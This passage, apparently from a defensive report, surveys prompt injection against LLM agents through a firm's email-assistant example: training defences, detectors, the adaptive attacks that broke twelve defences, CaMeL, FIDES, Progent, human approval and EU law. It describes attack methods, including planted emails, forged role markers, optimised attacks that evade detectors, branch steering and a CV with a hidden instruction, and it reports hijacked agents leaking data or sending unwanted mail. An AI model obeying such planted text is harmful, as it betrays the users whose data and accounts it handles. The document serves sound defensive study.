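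Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's current ranking a formal definition. Start with B<sub>0</sub>, the set of all possible answers, and go through the roles from the highest to the lowest. If C<sub>i</sub> is the set of answers that role i's instructions allow, then

B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ C<sub>i</sub> if at least one answer remains, and B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> otherwise.

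Suppose Brackwell's system prompt forbids revealing contract prices, and Ines asks for a two-sentence reply to a supplier. A reply can follow both instructions, which leaves only two-sentence replies that omit prices. If the supplier's email demands the prices, none of these replies can satisfy it, so the demand is ignored.

An email that asks the assistant to copy in another address is a harder case. Neither Brackwell nor Ines has excluded that, so on a literal reading of the formula the assistant should do it. OpenAI's Model Spec avoids this problem by giving tool results no authority of their own. Wallace and colleagues likewise trained their model to ignore every instruction on a web page, which is safer but prevents the model from doing tasks in which the user wants it to follow the page's instructions.

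The ranking also works only if the application labels each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that developers train models to give more weight to text labelled as privileged, so better training makes a labelling mistake more dangerous. OpenClaw made such a mistake when it gave strangers' group messages the user role. The ChatInject attack has a similar effect by putting forged role markers inside a tool result.

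*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a finer ranking, with five levels, and a training method that penalises worse violations more heavily. For example, a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules is worse than one that overrides a user's choice of format.

### Separate fields and preference pairs

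StruQ (2024) gives the model one field for instructions and another for data. Ordinary software removes any text in the data that imitates the boundary between the fields. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer does not follow it. The design resembles a parameterised query, except that it does not guarantee that the model will treat the data only as data.

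SecAlign uses similar examples but pairs each one with two answers. The preferred answer, y<sub>+</sub>, carries out the user's request, and the other, y<sub>−</sub>, carries out the planted instruction. For an input x, training reduces

−log σ( β [ log (π(y<sub>+</sub>|x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y<sub>+</sub>|x)) − log (π(y<sub>−</sub>|x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y<sub>−</sub>|x)) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, and π<sub>0</sub> is the same probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the good answer and less likely to give the bad one. Unlike StruQ, SecAlign uses examples that show the model what to avoid as well as what to do.

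Meta SecAlign, a later version for agents, has the best reported result. Its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues went on to attack it and eleven other defences. On the same benchmark, the 70-billion-parameter version completed 73% of ordinary tasks, compared with 57% for the Llama model it was built from.

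Both methods assume that data never contains an instruction the user wants followed. This assumption works when the user asks for a summary, but not when the user asks the model to do everything on a to-do list. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full. A defence that discards outside instructions therefore loses little usefulness on these benchmarks, though the loss may be much larger in real use.

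Training a model to separate instructions from data does little to protect it from false statements. Zhang and colleagues note that such a model may still accept a buyer's invented refund policy as evidence.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate model that checks the main model's input or output. It usually scores the text and flags anything above a chosen threshold. Most of the detectors Nasr and colleagues tested are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. They are easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change, but they rely on attacks looking different from ordinary text.

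The burden of false alarms depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose Brackwell's 100 employees each receive 40 harmless emails a day, or a million in total over 250 working days. Strangers also send them 100 malicious emails in that time. A detector catches 90% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless emails.

| | Emails | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90 |
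| Harmless | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is

90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Someone at Brackwell has to check about 111 harmless emails for every attack the detector catches. At two minutes per alarm, the work takes about 336 hours a year, and ten attacks still get through. If Brackwell blocked suspicious emails without checking them, Ines would lose a genuine message every two and a half days. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.009% for half of the alarms to be real.

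False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because an agent reads many texts for one task. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, and these errors are independent, a task that involves 20 harmless documents has a 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 18%, chance of at least one false alarm. This may help explain a result from Nasr and colleagues, in which an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defence but 39% with either of two detectors, Protect AI and PIGuard.

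The 90% catch rate is also optimistic. An attacker can keep rewording an email until the detector misses it, while harmless email still sets off as many false alarms. If the catch rate fell to 10%, only one alarm in a thousand would be real.

Other detectors use the main model's internal activity. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models in simulated banking tasks and found that hijacked agents obeyed injected instructions almost at once but were unusually uncertain about their next tokens. A detector that read the model's internal state just before a tool call identified unauthorised actions with high accuracy. Brackwell can't use this method on its main model because it only rents that model. A harder test would let the attacker optimise against the detector as well as the model.

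### The Attacker Moves Second

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported that they had largely or completely broken twelve published defences. Attack success rates against most of these defences had been near zero in the original evaluations.

The four kinds of attacker all followed the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them.

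- The gradient attacker needed the model's weights. The researchers found this method unreliable and used it against only one defence.
- The reinforcement learning attacker was a model that improved with practice. It had five tries in each session, and the researchers updated its weights across many sessions.
- The search attacker was a model that rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with a second model scoring each new version from 1 to 10. It could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario.
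- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the best automated result for each defence. The figures for spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, MELON and the four detectors come from agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A dash means the paper gives no comparable figure.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
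| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a defensive prompt found by optimisation | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful answers | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on separate instruction and data fields | – | All cases tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains on preference pairs | 2% | 96% |
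| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a document stops a model from repeating a secret code | Almost none missed | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 0% | 89% |

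RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the rest are mainly meant for prompt injection. The benchmarks differ, so the table isn't a ranking.

Some of these defences hardly worked even against a fixed attack. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro without any defence and 28% of the time with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as a use of delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues had advised against, so the result may not apply to versions that use random datamarking or encoding.

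At least one human attacker succeeded in every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both the humans and the search attacker tried, the search attacker succeeded in 69%, and the best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

The original tests of these twelve defences had mostly measured whether a defence stopped attacks that its developers already knew about. Some developers had also run automated attacks, but usually with general-purpose methods not adapted to the defence. A low attack success rate on such tests may be weak evidence of security. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted all the fixed attacks, but the search attacker succeeded against it 75% of the time. Wang and colleagues found automated optimisation in 14 of 37 papers on attacks, while developers still mostly test defences against handwritten attacks.

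Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of help. The search attacker could see the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger writing to Ines could not. A 95% success rate means that the attacker eventually found something that worked in 95% of scenarios, not that 95% of the stranger's emails would succeed. Some defences did make attackers need more attempts. The search attacker typically needed 37 queries to beat Meta SecAlign, compared with 14 for the ordinary Llama model. MELON cut the human attackers' success on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% of submissions to 0.4%.

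That extra effort matters little if the vendor sells the same assistant to anyone, because the attacker can buy a copy and make his 800 attempts in private. It would matter if he could practise only on Brackwell, where every failed email might alert someone. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against careless attackers, and Brackwell could use one for that purpose if it could tolerate the false alarms.

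The researchers left out designs in which an agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because such designs would inherently block the attack in most of the study's scenarios. These designs restrict the agent through controls outside the model.

### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks soon failed. Adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when new attacks against the current model were sought throughout training. Guo and colleagues applied this idea to OpenAI's instruction ranking.

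Each training task has a high-ranking instruction, such as "never reveal this PIN", and a gap for a conflicting message. A short program can check whether an answer obeys the instruction. An attacking model writes a message for the gap, tests it on the current version of the defending model, and revises it several times. The defending model then answers the final version repeatedly, and training rewards the answers that pass the check. As the defending model improves, attacks must become stronger to succeed. The method assumes that what the model learns from these simple tasks will carry over to real ones.

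Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way and hired 127 people to attack it. They offered a bounty for success, usually $510 per challenge.

| Model | Tasks broken | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor that checks answers | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

This is much better evidence than a score on fixed attacks, because the human attackers could adapt. However, they attacked the same kinds of task that the model had trained on, and guarding a PIN is simpler than handling Ines's mail. In tests of prompt injection through tools, the model's resistance rose from 44% to 100% against OpenAI's internal set of fixed attacks, but only from 88% to 91% on a public benchmark.

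The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Judges preferred GPT-5 Mini's answers to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 71% of the time before the training and 66% after it. The training included tasks that punish needless refusals. When the researchers left these out, average resistance to attack rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

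Adding more defences doesn't always make a model more resistant. Prompt sandwiching made the original GPT-5 Mini more resistant. After the model was trained to resist injection, however, such additions brought small gains in resistance and a larger loss of capability, and some made it less resistant. Zhu and colleagues also found that sandwiching raised one open model's hijacking rate from 82% to about 83%.

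Guo and colleagues then reversed the exercise, keeping the trained model fixed while an attacking model learned to beat it. The attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing, and the monitor slowed the rise but did not stop it.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The attacking model tries each attack on a simulated agent and can read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. It found an attack in which a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company published no attack success rates for the old and new versions, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became.

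### Whether better models can solve the problem

Training can make successful attacks rarer and harder to carry out. Anthropic's published attack success rates fell by more than half between two versions of Claude Opus, and people attacking GPT-5 Mini broke about a third as many tasks after the new training. People who expect models to solve the problem can point to these results, but the results don't prove that the rate will reach zero or stay low once attackers have studied the new model.

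In its December 2025 statement on Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering, though it expected its training loop to keep reducing the risk. Fortune (2025) reported the statement alongside research from Brave, a rival browser maker, which warned that all AI browsers are vulnerable to such attacks.

OpenAI's admission is more credible because the company had a commercial reason to sound more confident. But it is still a forecast, and the company's comparison with scams explains the forecast but doesn't prove it. Brave's warning is about existing browsers, so it doesn't show what a future model might do.

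Zhang and colleagues cite Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) for the more general point that an agent may be unable to verify the relevant context when it has to decide. Suppose a supplier emails Ines that its bank account has changed and that Brackwell's finance director agreed to this by phone. An honest supplier and a thief who has taken over the supplier's mailbox could send the same message. If nothing else in the context differs, the assistant must accept the change with the same probability, p, in both cases. It wrongly refuses the honest supplier with probability 1 − p and pays the thief with probability p. These two error rates add up to 1, so training can lower one only by raising the other.

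This proves that some attacks will remain possible against any model that must accept or refuse based on the context alone. The proof doesn't apply to an email that tells the assistant to forward a contract when Ines asked for a summary, since the context shows that she didn't ask for that. Better training could in principle stop all such attacks, although nobody has shown that it will. The bank account is different because the missing fact is outside the context, though Ines can get it by ringing the supplier on a number she already has.

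## Designing systems that limit harm when injection succeeds

No training method or filter stops every attack, so Brackwell should assume that its assistant will sometimes obey a stranger's email. The company can still decide how much the stranger gains. The design work has three steps:

1. List the untrusted text the agent reads, the sensitive data and systems it can reach, and the actions that have effects outside it.
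2. Where the job allows, remove one of these so that the agent never has all three at once.
3. Restrict what remains with ordinary software that checks each action, whatever the model has decided.

People tend to undercount the ways an assistant can send data out. Brackwell's assistant can send email, but it could also leak a contract price in the address of a web page it fetches, as in ShadowLeak. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, also counts loading an image and showing the user a link to click. A single tool can provide everything an attacker needs. GitHub's MCP server could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

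### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The lethal trifecta is Willison's name for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three. Vendors usually respond to a reported theft by closing the route the data took, but they can't do this for a customer who connects tools from several suppliers. Willison advises these customers to avoid the combination entirely.

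Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally.

The main difference is "change state". The trifecta describes data theft, while Meta's rule also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments.

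| Possible agent at Brackwell | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads email and contracts, and sends mail to any address | Present | Needs supervision |
| Reads email and can delete contracts, but can't send anything out | Absent | Needs supervision |
| Searches the web with no access to company data | Absent | Can run unsupervised |
| Reads email and contracts, and shows Ines a summary without links or images | Absent | Can run unsupervised |

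The summary in the last row could still be false. Meta excludes misinformation in an agent's answer from the harms its rule is meant to prevent.

Meta also allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions or another reliable method checks them. This exception makes the rule easier to adopt, but the protection then depends on how well that check works.

A session here means one continuous context. Brackwell could run web research in one session and email in another, but copying the research notes into the email session would bring the untrusted text along. Meta suggests a one-way switch within a session, in which the agent browses first, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Brackwell would have to keep communication off until it cleared the context.

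Ines's request to check a supplier's email against the contract and reply needs all three properties. Meta's example of an email assistant includes two restrictions that would still allow the job. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, though it would still read messages from an attacker who had taken over a supplier's mailbox. Alternatively, it could send mail only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

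### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Willison proposed another approach, the "Dual LLM" pattern, in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the actions, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them under names such as "email 1", so the privileged model can request a summary of email 1 without reading the email.

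A planted instruction can therefore corrupt the summary but can't make the quarantined model send anything. However, the agent still relies on the values that model returns, which an attacker can change. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds Bob's email address in a set of messages and tells him about a meeting. If an attacker gets the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead, the agent will send the message there while following its plan exactly.

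CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 at Google DeepMind, adds checks on those values. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, the system works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the trusted request into a complete plan, written in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It stores the results without showing them to the privileged model.
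3. Where the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores its answer as another value.
4. Every value has a label that records its sources and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

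### Ines's request, step by step

Suppose Ines names the supplier and gives its address. A simplified plan might look like this:

```
email = latest_email(sender="orders@supplier.example")
terms = search_documents("delivery terms for this supplier")
reply = quarantined_model("Do the dates match? Draft a reply.", email, terms)
send_email(to="orders@supplier.example", body=reply)
```

Brackwell's policy for sending mail could require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read everything that went into the message.

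| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | The supplier | Ines and the supplier |
| `terms` | Brackwell's signed contract | Brackwell's staff and the supplier |
| `reply` | Both of the above | Ines and the supplier, the only readers allowed for both |

The address came from Ines and the supplier may read the reply, so the interpreter sends it.

Suppose the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the contract to a stranger. The privileged model wrote the plan before anything opened the email, and the plan calls for only one message, to the address Ines gave. The quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but it has no mail tool. The worst it can do is write a bad reply, such as one that accepts a late delivery.

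A dishonest supplier could instead plant a request to reveal the highest price Brackwell would pay. If the document search had also returned an internal note with that price, `reply` would inherit the note's restriction to Brackwell's staff. The supplier would no longer be an allowed reader, so the policy would block the message.

The policy would also block a harmless reply that never mentioned the price, because the label records the reply's inputs, not its content. Ines would have to approve the message herself or repeat the request with a narrower search.

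### What the guarantee covers

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes but can't add a new sequence of actions. It also guarantees that the interpreter enforces the chosen policies on every tool call. Both guarantees assume that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

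If an attacker compromised Brackwell's mail vendor and altered its tool description, CaMeL would treat the description as trusted and could let it influence the plan. Ines could also undermine the guarantee by pasting a stranger's text into her own request.

The guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of the agent's answers, and CaMeL doesn't aim to prevent misleading summaries. Task tampering can still change a date or amount in a permitted action unless a policy requires that value to come from a trusted source.

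An attacker can also try to choose which branch of the plan the agent follows, which Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted the design for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner had to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and other events in advance, so its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. In one attack, the attacker disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already included dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The agent kept at most 57% of the leading models' usual performance.

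Information can also leak without appearing in a message. If a plan visits an outside website only when a contract contains a penalty clause, the site's owner can learn from the visit that the clause exists. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such side channels against their own system.

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent passed work to a database agent and a notification agent, and protected each with CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the summary, including that instruction, into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

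The researchers ran these agents without policies on tool calls, so the experiment tested only the guarantee about plans. On their wider benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. Their own version, which passes trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, reduced the rate to 0.0% but completed fewer tasks. Protecting each agent separately greatly reduced successful attacks on average, but an attacker who knew about the gap could still exploit it.

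### What CaMeL costs

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report the CaMeL paper's results on AgentDojo in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Agents solved 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without a defence. No attack within the CaMeL paper's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

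The seemingly small loss of seven percentage points may depend on which policies are enforced. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with policies enforced. Without them, it completed about twice as many, but some injections succeeded. The researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own rival system, and banking is only one part of AgentDojo, so their figure doesn't replace the 77%. Still, a buyer should ask whether a vendor measured usefulness and security with the same policies enforced.

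CaMeL is least suited to requests where untrusted text determines what to do next. If Ines asks the assistant to do everything on a supplier's checklist, the privileged model can't plan the work without seeing the checklist.

Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring a manager to approve a new supplier before the assistant writes to it. If a check fails, the planner can try to repair the plan. The checker treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

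### FIDES and Progent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that tracks how confidential and how trustworthy data is. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES chooses one action at a time. If an untrusted email entered the planner's context, everything the planner did afterwards would count as untrusted, and the policy might block it from sending mail. FIDES therefore keeps the email in a variable outside the context.

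The planner can get information about the email through a quarantined model that must answer in a fixed form. Ines's assistant could use this model to check whether the delivery dates match, and accept only "yes" or "no". The planner could then choose the next step based on the answer, which is more flexible than following a fixed plan. An attacker could still turn a "no" into a "yes", but couldn't fit a new instruction into the answer.

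With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. When policies were enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner on GPT-4o and 16% more on o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Without policy checks, every planner Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, remained vulnerable. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so if a developer forgets to label a new data source, even malicious data from it will be treated as trusted.

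*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) restricts tool calls without tracking where their contents came from. For Ines's request, its rules might allow the assistant to read the supplier's mail, search the contracts and send a message only to the supplier's address. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A model writes these rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. Separate software compares the old and new rules mathematically. It automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, but any change that adds permissions needs approval. A planted email might cause the model to propose a rule that lets the assistant write to a stranger, but that proposal would wait for approval. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

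Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL or FIDES because it sits between the agent and its tools. But if its rules allowed any text in a message to the supplier, Progent wouldn't stop a reply containing the confidential price, whereas CaMeL's labels could.

### Results against adaptive attackers

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, which also made many filters look better than they were. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an attack written to defeat it. The planted text described the harmful action as a routine step that already had permission, to try to get Progent's rule-writing model to allow it. They used Progent's default configuration, which let that model add permissions.

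| Average result | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, perhaps because its milder wording was also less persuasive to the agent. Narisetty and colleagues wrote only one attack template and ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They didn't try an attack that used only permitted actions, which is the obvious way around Progent. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach, and nobody had peer-reviewed their results. The experiment shows that Progent withstood one attempt, using about 15 times as many model calls per task.

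Ma and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks on ten defences, and some designs that used controls outside the model still gave protection.

Those controls can still contain mistakes. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced failures to causes such as loose limits on tools, incomplete isolation and policies that missed cases. Attacks aimed at these weaknesses succeeded up to four times as often against systems with loose limits, and exposed a previously unknown flaw in another system. *The LLMbda Calculus* also found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes handled labels unexpectedly. A design's guarantee holds only if the software implements the design correctly, so testers need to attack the interpreter and the policies as well as the model.

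### Trustworthiness, usefulness and delay

Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark for tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads, such as taking an account number from a document or choosing between two actions based on a report. They judged that 34 of 41 published defences couldn't support such tasks.

None of eight defences tested on GPT-4o-mini combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Trustworthiness here means both security and decisions that a person can explain. Task Shield, which uses another model to check whether each action serves the user's request, took about three times as long as the undefended agent. Progent took 79% as long as the undefended agent, but largely because it refused tasks early. It completed fewer than 30% of tasks even when there was no attack.

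Progent almost eliminated attacks that made the agent use the wrong tool. It did little against attacks that gave a permitted tool false information, such as a different account number, because the resulting call still looked legitimate.

The results don't prove that every defence must make this trade-off. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and Wang and colleagues didn't test CaMeL or FIDES.

### Human approval

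Several of these designs rely on a person to decide when software can't. Human approval can prevent irreversible harm, but it can fail in its own ways.

One problem with approval requests is that people start approving them out of habit. Suppose each of Brackwell's 100 employees approves 30 outgoing messages a day, or 750,000 in total over 250 working days. If ten of those are malicious, each employee will see one about every ten years on average, after approving 75,000 harmless messages. Ines will probably have stopped reading the requests long before then. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue".

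If the model that read the malicious email also writes the approval request, the attacker may be able to influence the wording. A request such as "Send the delivery confirmation to the supplier?" could conceal an unfamiliar address or an attached contract. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should show the exact recipient, the full message and the names of any attachments, and flag any address that Brackwell has never used before.

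Even an accurate request may lack a fact that Ines needs, as with the supplier's new bank account. The request should show where the account number came from, and Ines should have to phone the supplier before approving the request. An attacker could also split a theft into several messages that each look harmless, so the software should show related requests together.

Brackwell should require staff approval only for rare actions with serious consequences, such as writing to a new address or attaching a contract. If nobody responds to a request for approval, the application should cancel the action. Brackwell can test this control by occasionally sending staff simulated requests that they should refuse. If staff approve 40% of these requests, the control would stop only about 60% of similar attacks.

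### Choosing a design

The easiest large improvement for Brackwell is to have the mail tool refuse any recipient who isn't a colleague or on an approved list of suppliers and customers. Allowing replies to anyone who has written first would not help, because the attacker will have done so. The assistant should also do its web research in a separate session with no company data. Ines could then approve the few messages that go to new addresses or include contracts. A dishonest supplier on the approved list could still try to get confidential information in a reply, and preventing that would require labels like those in CaMeL or FIDES.

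| Design choice | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove private data, untrusted text or outward actions from a session | Theft that needs all three | The agent can't do some jobs, including Ines's request |
| Allow mail only to approved addresses | Direct emails to strangers | Staff must maintain the list, and other outward routes need their own limits |
| Dual-model pattern | Planted text choosing the agent's actions | Developers must rebuild the agent, and false values can still reach its tools |
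| CaMeL | New actions outside the plan, and data flows that break a policy | Nearly three times as many tokens, fewer completed tasks and policies to maintain |
| FIDES | Actions based on untrusted data, and leaks of confidential data, where a policy forbids them | Developers must adopt its planner and label every data source correctly |
| Progent | Tool calls outside the rules for the task | More model calls and refused tasks, with little protection against false information in permitted calls |
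| Human approval | Harmful actions that the person recognises | Delay and staff time, with less protection as requests become routine |

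## What standards and laws say, and why naming the attacks matters

Brackwell can restrict its own assistant, but it can't inspect how the developer trained the main model or read the mail vendor's code. It can ask both suppliers to meet a published standard and have an auditor check that they do. But if the standard never mentions prompt injection, a vendor might meet every requirement without testing for it.

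Most documents on these attacks are voluntary unless a contract or law requires a company to follow them. The EU's harmonised standards are also voluntary, but once the European Commission has published a standard's reference, regulators presume that a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

### What a general security rule leaves open

Many security rules require input validation, which means accepting only permitted input. This works when somebody can specify what to permit. An order form can accept whole numbers from 1 to 500 and reject everything else, but nobody can write a similar rule for Ines's email. The same sentence asking for the signed contract could be a colleague's ordinary request or a thief's instruction to the assistant. A vendor that limits the length of each email, checks attachments' file types and scans for viruses has validated its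 input in the usual sense, but the assistant is as easy to hijack as before.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends validating everything an agent receives and, as a separate control, using filters for prompt injection. It claims only that such controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

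General rules also leave open who is responsible. If a planted email makes the assistant leak a contract, the model's developer can say that Brackwell chose what the model reads and what it can do. Brackwell can reply that it can't retrain the model, and the mail vendor can say that its tool only delivered a message. All three would be right. In the EchoLeak case, only Microsoft could fix the fault, so making its customers solely responsible would not have helped.

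Leaving an attack's name out of a standard probably matters most in testing. An assessor who checks a product against the standard has limited time and has to justify each finding from the text. If the text lists evasion and data poisoning but not prompt injection, the assessor will test for the two it lists. A vendor that fails a prompt injection test could object that the standard doesn't require one.

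### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but its cybersecurity requirements in Article 15(5) apply only to high-risk systems. Brackwell's email assistant probably isn't one. If the company also bought a program to read job applications and rank the candidates, the Act would classify that use as high-risk. An applicant could attack the program through indirect prompt injection by hiding an instruction in his CV to rank him first.

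Article 15(5) first requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. On any ordinary reading, this general duty covers the applicant's attack, because he is authorised to send a CV but not to set the ranking, and his hidden instruction changes the program's output.

The article then lists attacks that technical measures must address "where appropriate". Prompt injection isn't on the list, so anyone who wants it to cover the CV has to fit the CV into one of the categories that are.

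| Listed in Article 15(5) | Does it cover the applicant's CV? |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | No, because he didn't touch the training data |
| Model poisoning | No, because he didn't touch a pre-trained component |
| "Adversarial examples or model evasion" | Arguably, because his input makes the model give a wrong ranking |
| Confidentiality attacks | Only if the CV also makes the program reveal something |
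| Model flaws | Arguably, because the model confuses data with instructions |

Evasion is the closest fit. The article describes it as input designed to make the model err, and the employer would certainly call the ranking an error. The vendor could answer that the model read an instruction and followed it, as it was trained to do, and that engineers usually test for evasion by making small changes to normal inputs. The broader reading of evasion is more convincing, because the article sets no limit on the size of the change. But a vendor could test only small changes and honestly believe that it had dealt with this item. "Model flaws" could include almost anything, so it doesn't help a tester much in deciding what to try.

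Direct injection fits the article less well. If an employee in Brackwell's HR department prompts the program to favour a friend, he is an authorised user, and it's doubtful that he counts as a third party. A malicious tool description fits the general duty better because it comes from outside, but it is neither training data nor a pre-trained component.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The vendor of the ranking program therefore has until December 2027 to comply, and regulators haven't yet had to decide which reading of Article 15(5) is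 right.

### The European standard drafted for the Act

Much of the answer may come from CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard usually called prEN 18282. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, wrote it at the Commission's request to support Article 15(5). The draft's scope repeats the article's list of attacks almost word for word.

The draft also defines both kinds of prompt injection. In the indirect kind, an attacker "embeds instructions within data that are later processed as input" to make the system behave contrary to its intended use. The notes list documents and web content as examples of such data, so the definition covers the applicant's CV.

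The clauses on security measures and testing give prompt injection much less attention, judging by how the committee has arranged them.

| Threat | Measures | Matching test heading |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Prevent, detect, respond, resolve, control | Poisoning resistance testing |
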